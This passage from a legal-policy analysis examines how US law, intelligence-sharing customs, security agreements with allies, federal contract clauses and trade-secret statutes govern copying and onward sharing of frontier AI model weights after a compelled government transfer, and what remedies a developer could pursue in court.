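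For a US agency, this exemption adds little to the ones it already has. It matters more to a defense contractor that has built a military version of a model and wants to send it to the British Ministry of Defence. The contractor must check that the technology isn't on a list of exclusions and that the transfer is below a set value. It is unclear how to value a copy of the weights. Classified transfers must also follow the usual security rules.

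The export rules constrain a developer much more than they constrain an agency. An agency would need a lawful program to send weights to an ally and, for a classified copy, disclosure approval. If it had those, export law would rarely stop it. But neither set of exceptions lets an agency make a transfer that another law forbids, so a developer could still rely on statutes that protect trade secrets.

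### When Washington held models back from Britain

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute is a government body that has tested leading models before their release since 2023, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico reporting summarized in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and also "because they're American companies."

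Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. There is no public sign that the White House used an export letter or any other legal order, and after June it may not have needed one. Kessler had told the House committee in July that companies now knew Commerce had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

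The White House reversed its decision within weeks. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeated the report and called the reversal a big win for Britain.

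This dispute was about access that developers gave to British testers. No US agency was sending Britain a copy, and there is no evidence that the institute asked for weights. The dispute shows that American officials may want priority even over their closest intelligence partner, and that Britain can sometimes change their minds. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a copy held by the US government. They might guard the weights more closely than access through an account, or they might send the weights to GCHQ for a joint operation while refusing the institute early access to the same model.

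The October reversal could even weaken a British request for weights, because testers who already have accounts would find it harder to show that they need the file. Britain's best answer would be that access through accounts can be withdrawn. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, the Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's models in June without warning or any contractual remedy. They call such access a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, and recommend that smaller powers negotiate guaranteed access and gain control over where models run, since few can afford to train their own. A plaintext copy would give an ally that control, at least until the model became outdated.

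American policy on such requests is hard to determine from outside the government. As of October 13, 2026, the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written that day, lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents sharing models with foreign governments.

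## What binds an ally once it has a copy?

Once the NSA has sent GCHQ an unencrypted copy of a model's weights, the United States relies on British officials to guard the file and keep track of its copies. Britain's duties come from a custom among intelligence services and from agreements between governments, both of which give the United States a say in where the copy goes next. The developer has at most a claim to compensation.

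### The third-party rule

Under the third-party rule, an intelligence service that receives information from a foreign partner may not pass it to anyone else without the partner's consent. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a European report on oversight, adds that the recipient may use the information only for the purpose of the original exchange. If the NSA gave GCHQ a copy of the weights, GCHQ would therefore need the NSA's consent to send them to Canada. The rule would not require the NSA to ask the developer before consenting.

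Services follow the rule mainly because they expect partners to share less with a service that breaks it. Courts play little part in enforcing it. Privacy International's *Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2019) reports that most countries have no domestic law on intelligence sharing, that most agreements are secret and that independent oversight is inadequate. Services also cite the rule when they refuse to show oversight bodies what they have received from abroad. If a British watchdog asked how many copies of the weights GCHQ had made, GCHQ might reply that it needed the NSA's permission to answer.

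The threat to stop sharing is some deterrent with AI models, because an ally that passed on this year's weights without permission might not get next year's. But the NSA would first have to find out. That could be harder than discovering a leaked intelligence report, which may turn up in a newspaper, because a third government could run a copied model on a closed network for years without anyone outside noticing.

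The rule also stops a service from receiving the same piece of intelligence through several partners and treating the repetition as confirmation, as the report's chapter *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* explains. Shared weights could cause a similar problem. If three allies use copies of the same model to interpret the same photograph, they will probably get similar answers, including the same mistakes, and may take the agreement for independent confirmation.

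### What the written agreements promise

The United States also signs security-of-information agreements, which set out how each government must treat the other's secrets. The US Department of State's *Implementing Agreement Concerning Security Measures for the Protection of Classified Military Information* (2013) contains the one with Iraq. Iraq is an unlikely recipient of frontier weights, but its agreement puts the standard promises in a single article. The recipient government promises:

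1. not to release the information to a third country's government, companies or people without the releasing government's written approval;
2. to protect it as well as the releasing government does;
3. to use it only for the purpose for which it was provided, unless the releasing government approves another use in writing;
4. to respect "private rights, such as patents, copyrights, or trade secrets" in the information.

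The agreement covers electronic information, equipment and technology, so it would clearly cover a classified copy of the weights, but it would not cover an unclassified one. The recipient may make as many copies as "required for official purposes", which in practice lets it decide how many it needs. The recipient must immediately report any loss or suspected compromise.

Only the releasing government can enforce these promises, and only through diplomacy. If Iraq gave American weights to a third country, the US government could complain, ask for the results of Iraq's investigation, request a visit by its security staff or stop sharing. Article 25 leaves all disagreements to consultations between the two governments and excludes courts, tribunals and "any other person or entity". A company therefore can't enforce even the promise about trade secrets. It would have to persuade the US government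 to complain, and an agency that had just taken the weights over the company's objections might be reluctant to help.

The United States can waive the limits on use and on sharing with third countries by giving written approval. The promise to respect private rights has no such exception, but the agreement doesn't define "respect". An ally could reasonably assume that the United States had settled any rights issues with the developer before sending the file.

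Australia's agreement, signed in June 2002, is a closer example of what binds a Five Eyes partner. It is binding in international law and, according to a committee of the Australian Parliament, replaced three older arrangements because the United States wanted a legally binding text. It covers all government departments and agencies, while the Iraqi agreement covers only military information. The committee describes similar rules on sharing information with third countries, protecting it and using it, and the same ban on taking disputes to court. The committee doesn't mention private rights, though its summary may have left them out. Officials told the committee that there was no formal monitoring regime, only regular contact between security staff and occasional visits.

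Governments can promise an owner more than this. Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), a defense arrangement, gives no authority to release information covered by intellectual property rights until the owner has authorized the release in writing. A developer would much prefer that clause because it would make the developer's consent a condition of the transfer.

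### Agreements that compensate the owner

The 1970 NATO Agreement on the Communication of Technical Information for Defence Purposes deals with private owners. The English text appears in *Natos avtal om överföring av teknisk information för försvarsändamål* (2024), which the Swedish foreign ministry (Utrikesdepartementet) published after Sweden joined the agreement. The agreement protects technical information that is explicit enough to use, useful in industry and not available to the public, a description that unreleased weights fit well.

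The protection applies only if the sending government communicates the information "as being proprietary". That government also sets the conditions, and a recipient that wants to change them asks the government, not the owner. Suppose the United States sends weights to Canada, labels them proprietary and limits them to Canada's signals intelligence agency. If the agency gives them to a Canadian company that uses them in its own products, Canada must, under its own law, compensate the developer for the damage. Canada would owe nothing under the agreement if the American conditions had allowed that use, and the agreement would not apply if the United States had sent the weights without labeling them proprietary.

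The agreement applies regardless of how the first government got the information, so it could cover weights that a developer handed over under an order. But it defines proprietary information as known only to the owner and "persons in privity with him", meaning people with a legal relationship to the owner, such as a contract. An ally could argue that the weights fall outside this definition because an agency that took them by force of law has no such relationship. That argument seems weak, because the definition is evidently meant to exclude information that is already public.

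Britain and Canada signed the agreement, and it has been in force for Canada since February 1971, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *NATO Agreement on the communication of technical information for defence purposes*. Australia and New Zealand are not NATO members, so it doesn't apply to them. The agreement covers only transfers for defense purposes. A model for signals intelligence would probably qualify, but one for processing tax returns would not.

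An older agreement with Britain is more favorable to the owner. The UK Government's *Agreement to facilitate the interchange of patents and technical information* (1953) applies when a company gives technical information to its own government, which then discloses it to the other for defense. If the second government uses the information without the owner's consent, the owner is entitled to compensation from the government that first received it, which here would be the United States. Because compensation depends on the owner's consent, the developer could have a claim even if GCHQ followed every American condition.

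The 1953 agreement may well still be in force. The NATO agreement lets its members keep earlier arrangements, and the US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still described such bilateral agreements in May 2025. However, the 1953 agreement covers information communicated "by or on behalf of the owner". That arguably includes weights that a developer delivered under protest, but it does not include weights that officials copied from a server.

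Even these agreements don't let a company sue. Two US Army lawyers, Saragovitz and Dobkin, concluded in *Patents, Technical Data and International Defense Agreements* (1968) that agreements like the one with Britain bind only the governments, so the company's rights depend on each country's domestic law. They also noted that Australia's agreement, signed in 1958, treats every transfer of technical information as for evaluation only. Australian officials who put a model into daily service would go well beyond evaluation, but again only the US government could object under the agreement.

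### The foreign assistance statute

One American statute does give the owner a claim of its own. The US Code's *Patents and technical information*, section 2356 of Title 22, lets an owner seek "reasonable and entire compensation" from the United States for some disclosures. Four things must be true:

- The law protects the information.
- The government holds it subject to restrictions that the owner imposed.
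- The government disclosed it in violation of those restrictions.
- The disclosure was connected with assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act, the 1961 law on foreign aid.

Weights that the developer had kept secret should meet the first condition as a trade secret. They are less certain to meet the second if the government compelled the transfer. The developer could attach restrictions to the file, but the government might argue that a company obeying an order can't set terms.

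The last condition would exclude most transfers to the Five Eyes. A model that the NSA sent GCHQ for joint work on intercepted calls would be hard to describe as foreign aid. The statute might apply if the Pentagon included a model in a military aid package for a poorer ally. Even then, the owner could get only money, because the statute makes compensation the "exclusive remedy".

Section 2356 also covers only disclosures by the US government. If Britain received the weights lawfully and then misused them, the developer would in practice have to sue in Britain, as Saragovitz and Dobkin point out. They found no reported court decisions under the section by 1968. In *Kaplan v. United States* (1957), decided under an earlier version, the court limited the remedy to disclosures to foreign governments. Saragovitz and Dobkin thought this reading too narrow, but it would not hurt a developer whose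 weights an agency had sent to a foreign government.

### Why nuclear secrets were easier to control

The United States has shared with Britain classified information about nuclear weapons, which is more dangerous than today's AI models, under written limits on passing it on. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, printed in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), let the two governments exchange this information and let the United States sell Britain a submarine reactor and its fuel.

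Neither government may pass the other's classified information, material or equipment to another country without permission. It doesn't need permission if the other government has told it that the same information has already gone to that country. The sender may also limit how widely the recipient distributes the information and specify which categories of people may see it. The recipient may use it only for defense plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless both governments agree on civil uses.

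Three conditions made these limits workable. First, there were few holders, partly because Congress allowed exchanges of weapons data only with countries that had already made substantial progress of their own. Only Britain qualified (Lowry 2018). Second, anyone who obtained a bomb design also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which governments can weigh and guard. Third, the main limits on sharing were in a statute, so officials could not relax them on their own.

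The United States could limit how many people handle the weights by sending them to a small team at one allied agency. A third country that stole the weights would need AI chips to run them, but these are commercial products that many countries already own. No statute limits frontier weights to particular countries the way Congress limited weapons data.

Some of the nuclear clauses would still suit weights. An agreement on atomic information required NATO to report to the United States on how it used the information and to list the people who held certain categories of it (UK Government, 1956). An agreement on weights could require similar lists of administrators and servers. The AUKUS countries still use the basic rule for submarine propulsion information. Each may share its own information with outsiders but needs permission to share what came from another member (Security & Defence PLuS,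 *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement (ENNPIA)*, 2022).

The 1958 agreement also covers what the recipient makes with the secrets. If British scientists used American information in an invention, Britain had to give the United States rights to the invention. The Iraqi security agreement has no comparable rule, which would matter for derivative models. If an ally retrained the weights, the new model would still contain most of the original, and the United States could reasonably insist that the old limits applied. That would be harder to argue if the ally had trained a separate model on the original's answers, because the new model would contain none of the original weights.

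### The ally's own agencies and contractors

Restrictions on third countries don't stop an ally from sharing the weights within its own country. Under terms like Iraq's, GCHQ could give a copy to the British Ministry of Defence without asking Washington, as long as the recipients had clearances, needed it for their work, and used it for the original purpose. To prevent this, the United States would have to set a narrower condition when it sent the weights.

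Private companies can receive copies too. Before Iraq releases American information to a contractor, it must clear the company's site and staff, much as the United States does with its own contractors, but it doesn't have to get American approval or report the release. Australia's agreement also covers contractors, and one of its aims was to let companies in each country compete for the other's classified contracts.

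Trade rules may widen this group for military versions of a model. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence FOI 753 2324 Documents for release* (2024) includes a defense trade treaty that lets an "Approved Community" of bodies in the two countries exchange many defense articles without individual export licenses.

The Pentagon's *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement* has a stricter ownership rule, which forbids release to any company that a third-country person or entity owns or controls, even one in the ally's own territory. Britain would need American consent to share the weights with a German-owned contractor in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so it would not count as third-country owned. If British officials cleared it to work on a government system that used OpenAI's weights, this rule would not stop them from giving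 it the weights.

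## Which legal duties restrict copying after a compelled transfer?

Under agreements between governments, a developer must rely on American officials to object on its behalf. It has more protection against a US agency if the two have a contract, which can limit how many copies the agency makes and who receives them. An agency that takes the weights by order may have no such contract. Laws that protect companies' secrets in government hands would still apply, but they restrict disclosure and don't limit the copies an agency makes for itself.

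### How a license limits copies

The government's rights to use, copy and disclose what a company delivers under a contract are called data rights. The narrowest ones for software are the "restricted rights" in the Defense Department's standard clause for noncommercial software, long numbered DFARS 252.227-7014. They normally apply to a program that a company developed entirely at its own expense and marked with the right legend. Besides running the program on one computer at a time, the government may then:

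- make the minimum number of copies it needs for backup, archiving or modification;
- modify the program, though the modified version stays under the same limits;
- transfer the program to another agency without asking the company, as long as the first agency destroys all its own copies and notifies the company.

The rule on transfers would suit a developer well because it would keep the number of agencies holding the model from growing. The NSA could give the weights to the CIA, for example, but it would have to delete its own copy. The rule on modified versions would also cover a model that an agency had retrained on its own documents.

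The government gets broader rights if it helped pay for the software. With "government purpose rights", an agency can share the program freely inside the government and let outsiders use it for government purposes, which the clause defines to include transfers to foreign governments. These rights become unlimited after five years unless the parties negotiate another period. A developer that accepted federal money to finish training a model could therefore lose control of the weights even without a compelled transfer.

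If the weights count as commercial software, the agency generally accepts the company's usual license if it complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Such licenses often limit the number of users, servers or sites. A limit on users does little to protect weights, because a single administrator can make many copies. A limit on sites is better, but an agency can hold many copies in one building. The developer's best protection is a license that names the machines that may hold the weights, counts backups as copies and requires the agency to delete every copy when the license ends.

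### The push for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed a different kind of limit, on what officials may do with a model. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" soon had a civilian counterpart in a draft AI clause, which the General Services Administration (GSA) released in March 2026. The GSA negotiates contracts that the whole government can buy from. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), called the clause the most comprehensive attempt so far to define the duties of contractors that supply AI.

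GSA's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that this license would have applied regardless of the vendor's commercial license terms.

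The draft defined "Government" broadly, as any body entitled to buy through GSA, which for some purchases includes state and local governments, and it let agencies' contractors use the system too. But officials would have operated the system "through agreed-upon methods", so an agency that had agreed to query a model remotely could not have used this license to demand the weights. The vendor would have kept ownership of its base models, and the draft gave no right to copy the weights or pass them on.

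The draft was less clear about models that an agency had paid to customize. The government would have owned "Custom Developments", including changes made by fine-tuning, but not intellectual property that existed before the contract. If fine-tuning altered every weight, the agency would have owned the changes and the vendor the original, but nobody could have usefully separated the two within the file. The agency could have cited its ownership to justify sending the file to others, and the vendor could have objected that the file also contained its base model.

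GSA narrowed its proposed AI contract clause in June after companies objected. The revised draft would let the government use a model only for the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also stated that a contractor need not disclose its source code, model weights or trade secrets.

GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, so contracting officers could use it before any formal rulemaking. Officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It took effect on October 19. Will does not list removal of the protection for weights among the changes since June, so that protection probably survives. The final clause also defines the contractor's "Background Data" broadly, covering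 intellectual property that existed before the contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Weights trained with private money seem to fit that definition.

The final clause overrides any commercial terms that conflict with it. But a vendor's ban on copying the weights should still apply, since the clause's purpose doesn't require an agency to copy them. GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data inside a vendor's system. For example, contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

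On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, giving agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The discount applies to usage measured in tokens, so agencies are paying for the model's output and don't receive its weights.

If an agency held the weights under a license permitting "any lawful use," officials could argue that sending a copy to an ally is a lawful use. The developer could answer that a right to use the weights does not include a right to give them to someone else, and courts generally presume that a nonexclusive copyright license can't be transferred without the owner's consent. The developer has the better argument but could still lose, partly because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. A license that permits any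 lawful use should therefore also expressly forbid the agency from passing the weights on.

### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI accepted wording close to Hegseth's and relied on other terms to limit the department's use of its AI system. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and updated on March 2, quotes contract language that lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to several conditions on weapons and surveillance.

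OpenAI described the deployment as "cloud-only". It runs its own safety software around the model, keeps cleared employees involved, and does not install models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. If the department can only reach the model through this service, it has no file to copy. This protects the weights better than any promise about use, but the protection depends on who controls the cloud. OpenAI's statement does not identify the cloud provider or the holder of the encryption keys, and the government might control the building if the model runs in a classified data center.

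The published terms of OpenAI's agreement with the department do not address copying the weights or passing them to others, but they limit which parts of the department may use the service. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use it, and OpenAI said serving them would require a new agreement. A developer that delivered weights could ask for a similar term naming the offices allowed to hold them.

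OpenAI said the contract also refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not widen what the department may do with its models. A developer could use a similar clause to hold an agency to today's rules on onward sharing.

OpenAI has said it could terminate the contract in response to a breach. With a cloud service, the company can enforce termination by switching the model off. If the weights are on the government's own disks, terminating the license would make further use unlawful but wouldn't stop it. OpenAI could face this problem at Los Alamos, where its weights are on a government machine.

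### Does a compelled transfer leave any contract?

An order under the Defense Production Act can take the form of a contract. The Commerce Department's regulations for these "rated orders", which take priority over other customers' orders, let a company refuse if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer could try to use this rule to keep its usual ban on copying. But a company that has never sold its weights has no established terms for such a sale, and Commerce can direct it to accept the order anyway.

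If the president instead allocated the weights, there might be no contract, only the conditions in the allocation order. Officials could include limits on copying in that order, but they would have little reason to unless the developer asked or they wanted its cooperation later, for instance in running the model.

A developer that signs an agreement under threat does have a contract, but it contains only the limits the developer managed to negotiate. The public might not hear about the negotiations. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling against Anthropic could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

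A developer in this position should first ask for limits on which machines may hold the weights and which offices may use them, a ban on further transfer, and a deletion date. An agency that only wants to run the model gives up little by agreeing, so a refusal would suggest that the agency planned to share the weights.

### The promises in Executive Order 14409

The government has promised some protection to developers that voluntarily let it test their models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several departments to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

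Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements could address most of a developer's fears if officials wrote them out in detail. For example, an insider-risk rule could limit the number of administrators, and a nondisclosure rule could stop one agency from passing the model to another.

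The order does not specify any of this, and the word "appropriate" leaves the content to the departments. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring section 3(b)(ii). It could perhaps sue over a signed agreement that contained the same promises, since that agreement might be a contract.

The framework should supply the missing detail, but Conner reported that it was still unpublished on October 13, more than two months after the order's 60-day deadline. Companies that take part may have seen it, but outsiders can't tell whether it covers copies or whether, when the 30 days end, testers must delete what they received.

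Another part of the order supports wider access. Section 2(c)(iii) directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The two parts are compatible because a hospital would need only an account, not the weights. But an official who wanted to share the weights could cite this section as permission.

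The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, and notes that the voluntary framework leaves gaps if developers decline to take part. Because the framework is voluntary, an agency that had ordered a developer to hand over its weights could also say that the framework's promises did not apply.

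### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, even if no contract exists. The Act applies however the official received the information through government work, so it would cover weights that an agency obtained by order. An official who violates it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also lose the job.

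The act covers officers and employees of the United States and a few other groups, such as private-sector staff on loan to an agency under one federal exchange program. It does not generally cover employees of contractors. An NSA employee who gave the weights to a friend at a rival company could go to prison under the act. A contractor's administrator working at the NSA probably could not for doing the same, though other criminal laws might apply. The act also mostly excludes the scientists at Los Alamos, because they work for Triad, a private company. A support contractor's agreement with the developer fills some of this gap, but that protection depends on the contract.

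The act forbids officials to publish, divulge, disclose or make known the protected information, but it does not list copying. An agency could put the weights on fifty of its own servers without violating the act, although each additional copy gives someone another chance to take the weights.

The Trade Secrets Act bans only disclosures "not authorized by law". The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing data about its workforce. The Court held that the act covers official decisions to release information as well as leaks by individuals. An agency's regulation can authorize a disclosure, but only if Congress delegated the power to issue it and the agency followed the proper procedure. The Court found that a general statute letting department heads manage their own records did not delegate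 that power.

This test would matter most when an agency wanted to send weights outside the federal government. A presidential memorandum that encourages sharing, such as NSPM-11, is doubtful authority by itself, because Congress did not delegate the power behind it. The statute on support contractors is much firmer authority for sharing weights with the companies it covers. The Defense Production Act might also authorize sharing, since officials could argue that giving the weights to a defense contractor was an allocation under the Act.

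Giving GCHQ a copy would also be a disclosure to an outsider. The Pentagon could rely on its rule allowing the release of privately owned technical information to foreign governments, sometimes over the owner's objection. Whether that rule passes the *Chrysler* test depends on the statute behind it, and it is not obvious that any statute covers a secret that the government ordered a company to hand over. For signals intelligence, officials might also claim that the president's constitutional powers are sufficient authority.

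**Sharing inside the government.** The Trade Secrets Act's phrase "makes known in any manner" could in theory cover an official who shows a trade secret to a colleague at another agency, but few government lawyers read it that way. In 1999 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions agencies treat as binding, concluded that the act did not forbid agencies from exchanging regulatory information. On this view, the NSA could give the weights to the FBI for official work without any special authority. A developer could fairly reply that the opinion was about supervising financial institutions, not about a product that the second agency would otherwise have to buy, but the act's text does not make that distinction.

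The act's penalties are also hard to enforce against officials who carry out an agency's decision to share the weights. Only the Justice Department can bring charges, and it would be prosecuting officials for doing what their own agency wanted. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court required proof that the official knew the information was confidential, meaning that law, regulation or agency policy forbade its disclosure. An official who followed an agency policy of sharing models would therefore be very hard to convict. The penalties are more useful against an employee who steals the weights. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. They would bring that challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, and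 could argue that the disclosure would violate the Trade Secrets Act. A developer could use this route only if it learned of the decision.

### The confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act

Section 4555(d) of Title 50, part of the Defense Production Act, forbids publishing or disclosing confidential information, with a penalty of up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. It is stronger than the Trade Secrets Act in two respects. First, it applies to "any person" who willfully violates it, so it would bind a contractor's administrator or a scientist at Los Alamos. Second, the company can trigger it by requesting confidential treatment when it hands over the information.

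The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause covers only information "obtained under this section", which means through the government's power to demand reports, inspect records and take testimony. President Biden used that power on AI developers in 2023. An order for the weights themselves would more likely come under Title I, as a contract or an allocation, and the clause would not cover weights obtained that way. A developer's safety report about a model could therefore have firmer protection than the model itself.

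To take the weights using the power to collect information, officials would have to argue that a file of weights is information or a record, which is plausible, and that they needed it to administer or enforce the Act. That might justify obtaining a copy to study whether industry could meet military needs, but it would not easily justify having intelligence analysts use the model. Using this power would also bring the weights under the clause, so an agency that planned to share them would have reason to avoid using it.

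As worded, the information power continues for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, so officials could still try to use it if Congress let the Act expire on December 11.

Even where the clause applies, the president can lift it by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The clause doesn't require a hearing or notice to the company. A 2012 executive order delegated most of the president's powers under this part of the Act to the heads of agencies, apparently including the power to lift the clause. An official who wanted to share the weights might therefore also decide whether they stayed confidential.

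The clause bans disclosure without defining it, and the argument about sharing between agencies would probably have the same result as under the Trade Secrets Act. A developer should still request confidential treatment in writing, whatever authority the order cites. The developer loses nothing by asking, and the request would help prove that officials knew the weights were secret.

### Could anyone request the weights as a public record?

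The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask an agency for its records, but a competitor's request for the weights would almost certainly fail. If the agency had classified the weights, it could refuse on that ground. If not, the act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Developers keep their weights private, but a developer that handed them over under protest might not have received an assurance. A written request for confidentiality would help here too. The weights might also qualify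 as a trade secret, in which case the assurance wouldn't matter.

If the agency had retrained the model, a requester might have a slightly stronger case, because they could argue that the government made the new weights and did not obtain them from anyone. The agency could answer that most of the file's contents still came from the developer. It could also argue that a model is not an agency record. In 1998 a federal court in California accepted a similar argument about video-conferencing software created at a contractor-run Energy Department laboratory.

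The exemption only permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act normally requires it to do so. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify a company before releasing its confidential business information to a requester. Neither rule requires an agency to notify the developer when it sends the weights to another agency, because that transfer doesn't involve a public records request.

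### Laws that do control onward sharing

Congress has written tighter rules for other industries' secrets. Chemical companies must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) details of their products, and section 2613 of Title 15 limits who else may see the confidential parts. The EPA may share them with other federal officials only for duties under health or environmental laws, or for a specific law enforcement purpose. It may share them with contractors only if they need them for work connected with the statute. State officials must ask in writing and have an agreement that ensures the information is protected. The statute has no exception specifically for foreign governments.

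This statute also closes gaps in the Trade Secrets Act. For criminal penalties, it treats a contractor's employees as federal employees, and it covers former officials as well as current ones. A similar law for AI models would let the NSA share weights with named agencies for stated purposes, and a contractor's administrator who leaked them would face the same penalty as an official.

Under section 20.89 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may give a company's confidential commercial information to a foreign regulator that does similar work. The regulator must first show in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information. It must also promise not to disclose the information without the company's written permission, unless the FDA confirms that the information is no longer confidential. Either the company must also have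 agreed to the exchange, or the FDA must find that one of a few other grounds applies, such as the interests of public health.

An American drug company can have a say in what a foreign government does with its secrets, which AI developers do not get under the usual security agreements between governments. Trade secrets such as manufacturing methods have stricter protection, and sharing them abroad generally requires the company's consent. Weights resemble a manufacturing method more than a sales figure, because the holder can use them to make the product.

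Since August 2025, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act has required the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection.

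Article 78 of the EU AI Act could apply to weights because the Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through an account or by "further appropriate technical means". Its duty to delete is the main protection that American law lacks. Neither the Trade Secrets Act nor the confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act requires an agency to delete a company's secrets once it has finished with them.

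All three regimes were designed for regulators, which need to inspect a secret but not use it. A chemical regulator, for example, doesn't manufacture the chemicals it reviews. An intelligence agency would want to run the model every day, and could say for years that it still needed the weights. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so Article 78 wouldn't cover a European intelligence service that held a model for its own work.

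## What could a developer win in court if the government copied too widely?

A developer whose weights have spread further than the law or a contract allows could ask a court to stop the sharing or to award it money. An order to stop the sharing is more useful, since nobody can reliably undo a copy, but the developer would have to learn of the plan in time. Money is easier to win in principle, but in software cases federal courts have based awards on the government's use of a program rather than the number of copies, and owners have received a tiny fraction of what they claimed.

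### Stopping a disclosure

To stop a disclosure, a developer could ask a court to review the agency's decision, as *Chrysler* allows. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in a concurring opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that the reviewing court "can prevent any disclosure that would violate" the Trade Secrets Act.

Chrysler had filed its data to comply with anti-discrimination rules, but a developer that delivered weights under a contract faces an extra obstacle. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington. Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* explains that in an ordinary contract case this court can't order an agency to keep its promise (specific performance). Government lawyers would therefore try to describe a suit over weights as a contract dispute.

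Megapulse, a maker of navigation transmitters, overcame that argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Megapulse, Inc. v. Lewis* (1982). It had worked for the Coast Guard under a series of contracts and had marked some of its engineering drawings "limited rights data". The Coast Guard at first required rival bidders to sign licenses before seeing the drawings. When several bidders objected, the agency decided that Megapulse had probably not paid for all the development itself and announced that it would drop the restrictions.

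Megapulse asked for an injunction covering six drawings out of about 4,000 documents. The trial judge thought the company had made a case for an injunction, but he concluded that he had no power to hear a contractor's complaint. The appeals court ruled that he could hear it and sent the case back. Courts applying *Megapulse* now ask whether a company's right comes from the contract or from some other law, and whether the company is really seeking a court order or money.

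That test has been harder to apply since 2025. In two orders that year, the Supreme Court treated claims over canceled federal grants as contract claims that belong in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says* (2026) reports that another appeals court followed those orders in January.

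In August the full D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, voting 6–4 to keep an injunction that protected climate grants, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* notes that the one-page decision left questions open. The court then put the ruling on hold so the EPA could ask the Supreme Court to intervene (Mealey's *En Banc D.C. Circuit Stays Mandate Of Split Ruling* (2026)).

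These cases are about grants and don't overrule *Megapulse*. But the government could cite the Supreme Court's orders against any developer whose complaint depends on the wording of a license. A developer that gave up its weights under a government order, with no contract, might get an injunction more easily, because its case would have to rest on the Trade Secrets Act.

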